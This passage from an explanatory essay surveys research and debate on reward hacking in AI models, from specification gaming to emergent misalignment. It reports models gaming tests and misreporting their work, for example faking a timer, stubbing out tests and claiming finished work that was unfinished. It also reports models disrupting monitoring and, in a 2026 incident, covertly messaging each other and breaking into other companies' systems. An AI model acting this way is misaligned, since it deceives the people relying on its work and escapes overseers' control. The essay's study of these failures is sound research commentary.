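Trial and error may also have moved earlier, into training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four openly available reasoning models with the versions they were trained from. Reinforcement learning on reasoning had raised the rate of specification gaming by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase across the models was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. A model may learn a habit over many attempts in training and then apply it immediately to a new task, as o3 did with the graphics chip.

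The comparison does not prove this, because some of the earlier versions struggled with the more complicated tasks and never got far enough to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also could not tell whether training had rewarded actual cheating or had only taught a style of reasoning that leads to it.

### Two meanings of reward hacking

*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay from March 2026, argues that people use "reward hacking" to mean two different things. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task it was given in its instructions. Diagnosing misspecified-reward exploitation requires looking at how the model was trained, whereas task gaming is visible from behaviour alone, whether or not the model receives any reward.

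| Case | Misspecified-reward exploitation | Task gaming |
|---|---|---|
| The boat and the flipped brick | Yes | No |
| Flattery by chatbots trained on human ratings | Yes | No |
| o3's copied answers and altered timer | Not shown | Yes |
| Cheating at chess | Not shown | Yes |
| Shortcuts in the tests by Prasad and colleagues and Gui | Not shown | Yes |
| Stub files in OpenAI's training run | Yes | Yes |

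The essay sorts the boat, the brick, the chess games and METR's cases this way. OpenAI's stub files belong in both categories because passing the tests was both the model's task and what its training rewarded. Most of the other early examples resemble the boat. For example, the program that wrote disjointed summaries had learned from the score it exploited. The evolved radio and GenProg's empty lists fall outside the strict definition, which concerns reinforcement learning, but selection had favoured them for their scores in much the same way.

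So the coding cases differ from the boat race in more than the agent's ability. The Palisade paper introduced specification gaming with examples of badly chosen training rewards and then showed models cheating at chess, but it did not examine the models' training. Gui calls the searches he observed a "learned shortcut", picked up in training environments that leaked the answer. That is plausible, but he did not study training either.

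Task gaming can have other causes. The essay cites experiments in which models began to game tasks after training on documents about reward hacking, or after training that rewarded only correct results. It also mentions speculation that well-designed rewards teach persistence, which turns into cheating when a task is too hard. Weng had described a related effect in 2024, when a language model that repeatedly revised a tweet to attract more engagement made it more toxic, although nobody was training the model at the time.

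The right remedy depends on the cause. Popov and colleagues fixed the flipped brick by correcting the reward. If task gaming has other sources, correcting the rewards used in training will not be enough, and the essay suggests making models more willing to admit failure. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found some support for this. In one of their settings, a file that should have described a task was empty, and models often made up an answer. When the prompt told them to skip any task they could not solve, the rate fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7 percent. A similar option worked less well in their programming tasks.

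The distinction would be less clear for a model that cared about reward for its own sake, because it would treat training itself as a task to game. The essay says nobody had yet observed such a model. In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research published a relevant experiment. According to Rogero, they taught o3 what its users and developers wanted and what a grading program preferred, then made the two conflict. o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on.

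## Who changed their mind, and how far?

Alex Irpan, who in 2018 had found the lesson of the boat race too obvious to need an article, moved to Google DeepMind's AI safety team in 2024. He moved partly because he wanted a change after eight years in robotics and was unsettled to have become one of the most senior people on his team. He had considered leaving three years earlier. He also preferred reinforcement learning, while robotics researchers were turning to methods that copy human demonstrations, and he expected useful agents to appear in software sooner than in robots.

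Irpan's argument for working on safety began with a point he had accepted in 2018, that a system can easily optimise something other than what its designer wants. People cope by watching their systems closely, but he doubted that this would still work once a system's output was too good for people to judge or too plentiful for them to inspect. He expected superhuman AI in his lifetime. He thought the chance that existing methods would produce it was low, but higher than he was comfortable with.

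He put the risk of catastrophe at around 2 percent, and thought a risk of that size was worth working on. He reached the figure by asking how likely transformative AI is by some date, how likely it then is to pursue goals, how likely such a system is to seek power, and how likely it is to succeed. With invented answers of 50, 50, 40 and 20 percent, the product is 2 percent. Someone who became certain that such systems pursue goals would raise the second answer to 100 percent, but the product would rise only to 4 percent. Evidence that greatly changes a person's answer to one question may therefore change their final estimate only a little.

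Irpan reported one clear change of mind. He used to think the best thing for alignment was to put AI products into customers' hands while the stakes were low, because this would provide more data. After ChatGPT reached customers, he wished companies had done more safety research. He now thought the market was good at removing obstacles to profit, but that companies were willing to ignore hard problems that were not in the way. He wrote this before METR caught o3 copying the reference answers, so cheating by coding agents cannot have been the cause.

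### Turner and the target of training

Alex Turner, another safety researcher, had predicted that reinforcement learning would not produce systems that mainly pursue the reward signal for its own sake. The coding agents seemed to refute this. Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not be about reward. He disagreed with people who concluded that a trained system must, by definition, want reward because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot fetches a diamond, for example, the robot may come to pursue diamonds and not button presses.

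When language models began to cheat on tests, people asked him whether reward was the target after all. He nearly agreed and drafted a post admitting that some of his predictions had failed, but then he remembered that his essay had not been about specification gaming.

In a later essay, Turner blamed the word "reward". Amodei and colleagues had used "reward hacking" in 2016 both for pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, which could include tampering with it, and for ordinary specification gaming, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. Turner had doubted only that systems would pursue the signal itself, and he thought nearly everything researchers had observed was ordinary gaming.

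Turner's main evidence was *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a study in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. That supports his view on tampering, but it is weaker evidence about what the model was aiming at in the other trials, because a system could pursue reward without modifying its reward function. Turner acknowledged that nobody knew how to test reliably for that aim. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may only mean doing well, or may be repeating what it has read about AI.

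He withdrew one of his 2022 arguments. Picturing a robot that learned from scratch, he had reasoned that a system would form its goals early in training, before it had a concept of reward. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen an existing tendency to think about it. He now considered reward-seeking more likely, partly because a model may have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems seek reward.

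He still predicted that it would not arise spontaneously. To prove him wrong, he said, ordinary training would have to produce a system that chose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, more than 70 percent of the time and in varied settings. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. The 2026 experiment in which o3 favoured a grading program over its users comes closer to this than copying test answers does, but favouring a grader is not the same as tampering with its score.

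Several of his commenters thought the distinction might matter little in practice. One suggested that models like o3 "want" to solve the task, in a sense closer to passing the check than to satisfying the user. If that tendency grew, reinforcement learning could become unsafe for much the same reasons as if the models wanted reward itself. Another pointed out that a model in everyday use usually has no reward signal to overwrite, so the two kinds of system would behave alike. A third argued that the distinction could matter, because protecting the reward mechanism becomes much more important if a system really pursues the signal, and future systems may keep learning from rewards while people use them.

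Someone also asked how Turner's distinction applied to a model that changed a timer to make its program look fast. One person replied that the timer was an input to the reward function, like a camera, so this would be ordinary gaming, but conceded that some cases would be borderline.

### Mundane misalignment

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt disagreed with the many people, especially at AI companies, who thought existing language models were genuinely trying to do what they were supposed to do. He called the models misaligned in a "mundane behavioral sense" because they oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. His complaint did not depend on the models wanting reward.

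In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. The model's summary described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it replied that it had not.

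Its successor, Opus 4.6, cheated more, though he had also begun to give it harder tasks. On some kinds of task it cheated well over half the time. He once asked a model to merge several competing solutions to a problem, and it did not warn him that one of them blatantly cheated, though it told him immediately when he asked.

Greenblatt thought the models had learned a jumble of habits that make work look successful, helped along by something like motivated reasoning. He did not conclude that they had coherent bad goals or were sabotaging his work on purpose. He guessed that the main cause was poor grading during training on tasks that are hard to check. This is close to the old diagnosis of the boat race, with the appearance of success as the proxy. He still thought the problem would end in catastrophe if nobody solved it, because people may soon have to hand safety research over to AI systems,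 and much of that research is hard to check.

He also expected improvement. He thought there was about a 70 percent chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45 percent chance that it would virtually disappear. Both forecasts assume tasks as hard for the future models as his were for the current ones. He thought similar trouble was very likely to persist on work that no program can check and that experts disagree about.

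These are the impressions of one heavy user, who is unusual in often leaving agents to work alone for long periods on very difficult projects. He expected people who closely supervise ordinary programming to see much less of this behaviour. Another writer recognised the behaviour but saw it as a set of reflexes, because Opus agrees when the user explains that the habit is annoying, then carries on. If Opus were pursuing a goal such as satisfying the user, the writer argued, it should stop after that explanation.

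The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for much longer, thinks the record as a whole is getting worse. In its September 2026 overview, Rogero describes a progression from the boat to deliberate cheating and then to coordinated cyberattacks. But Rogero also reports mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark gave the same result, except among Claude models, but on another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less.

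### Reasons to worry less

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discussed the boat race in *AI as normal technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They agreed that designers invite such failures when they train an agent to maximise a single score over a long period. But they expected such agents would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended, real-world settings.

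"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show this. It compares the risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and more measurements settled the question.

Like Garfinkel, they expected organisations to shut down and redesign an over-literal system long before trusting it with anything important. Their example was a robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly. The argument is strongest when failures are easy to see. But a coding agent that games its tests can pass the screening that should have caught it, and Greenblatt's agents were already in use.

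Besides screening, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to limit what an AI system can reach, make its actions reversible and keep people in charge of important decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they went further, writing that people can control AI without aligning it and that this does not seem "particularly hard". AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, argued against this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect the two camps to meet halfway. They described both views as whole worldviews and thought that if theirs was wrong, it was more likely to be wrong as a whole than slightly wrong.

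The new evidence has also not persuaded Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, that catastrophe is likely. He had argued earlier that if the long-term concerns were real, more evidence would appear and people would take it seriously. In a December 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin listed several arguments for expecting catastrophe, including the lying and reward hacking of existing models, and Shah agreed that he found none of them sufficiently persuasive. He still expected people to see the problems coming, which is consistent with his earlier position.

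A narrower doubt concerns the instructions the experiments gave the models. One critic of Palisade's chess experiment compared the model to landscapers whose client points to some scattered branches and asks them to clear up the mess. The client has reason to worry about the landscapers if they demolish a white gazebo, but if they clear away an unlabelled sculpture made of branches, the client gave bad instructions. An opponent replied that nobody had ever held the boat race to this standard, and that the boat was not malicious either. The critic then restated the argument without mentioning malice, and the opponent found it much clearer. The opponent still valued the experiment because they had been unable to predict with confidence what the models would do.

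### Does cheating spread?

If learning to cheat on programming tests also makes a model untrustworthy elsewhere, even trivial cheating is serious. Anthropic reported this effect in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. "Emergent misalignment" means broad bad behaviour that results from training on a narrow fault.

The researchers first trained a model on documents written to describe ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users, disrupted monitoring and sabotaged safety research in tests unrelated to those tasks. Further training on human ratings removed this behavior from casual chats, but Rogero reports that it persisted in more complex tasks.

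Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting, worked better. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission is following an instruction, so training does not reinforce disobedience along with the cheating. The model still learns to cheat, but it is less likely to pick up other bad behaviour as a result. Researchers do not fully understand why this works, later work found gaps in it, and Anthropic recommended it only alongside other defences.

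Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated part of Anthropic's experiment with openly available models and competitive programming problems in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). The models learned to cheat consistently, but broader misbehaviour appeared in only some models and runs. It was most visible in a test where the model could disrupt monitoring and another where it could frame a colleague. Asking the models to cheat produced the highest average rate of misalignment, apparently the reverse of Anthropic's result. In the discussion of their post, Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much from this.

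Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found that cheating did not spread to broader misalignment. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of coding tasks that the models could cheat on. Both learned to cheat, although they were given no documents about cheating. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it got past one set of tests by replacing the computer's command-line program with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more in unfamiliar settings, including Palisade's chess experiment. But they scored about zero on the six tests of broader misalignment from Anthropic's study, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted monitoring, which it had also done before the training.

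Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke the spread by reversing the inoculation. Partway through training, they told the models that cheating was unsafe and a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model. The models briefly stopped cheating and their rewards fell, but the rewards recovered when the models started cheating again. Their behaviour on the other tests hardly changed.

Both models are capable of emergent misalignment, since they developed it when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour. The difference may come from Anthropic's documents, which could have taught its model to treat cheating as a single trait of a malicious character. Another possibility is that varied tasks teach a collection of separate tricks instead. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledged that their training may have been too weak or too narrowly focused on software. A commenter on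 their post said they knew of several failed, unpublished attempts to produce the effect through reinforcement learning. If so, the published results make it look more reliable than it is.

Yudelson and Ivanov's result counts against the view that cheating on tests is a sign of a generally malicious model. It fits better with the position of Greenblatt, who supervised the project and had described models that pursue the appearance of success without any larger plan.

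### Harm outside the laboratory

In the 2020 exchange about warning shots, one commenter reserved the term for events that killed someone or cost millions of dollars. The closest candidate is the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Rogero, models in training had already spent more than two months exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed when the system crashed in early July, fixed the flaws and continued the training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate.

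About 1,200 agents were eventually involved, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Hugging Face locked out the last of them on 13 July, and OpenAI discovered the attack six days later, after other agents had broken into its own computers. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander called the attack a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. He thought that training models to act as agents had brought back the old worry about the paperclip machine. The intrusion was real and forced Hugging Face's security team into an emergency response, but it did no major damage to the company's systems or customers, so it fell short of the harm that the commenter had demanded in 2020.
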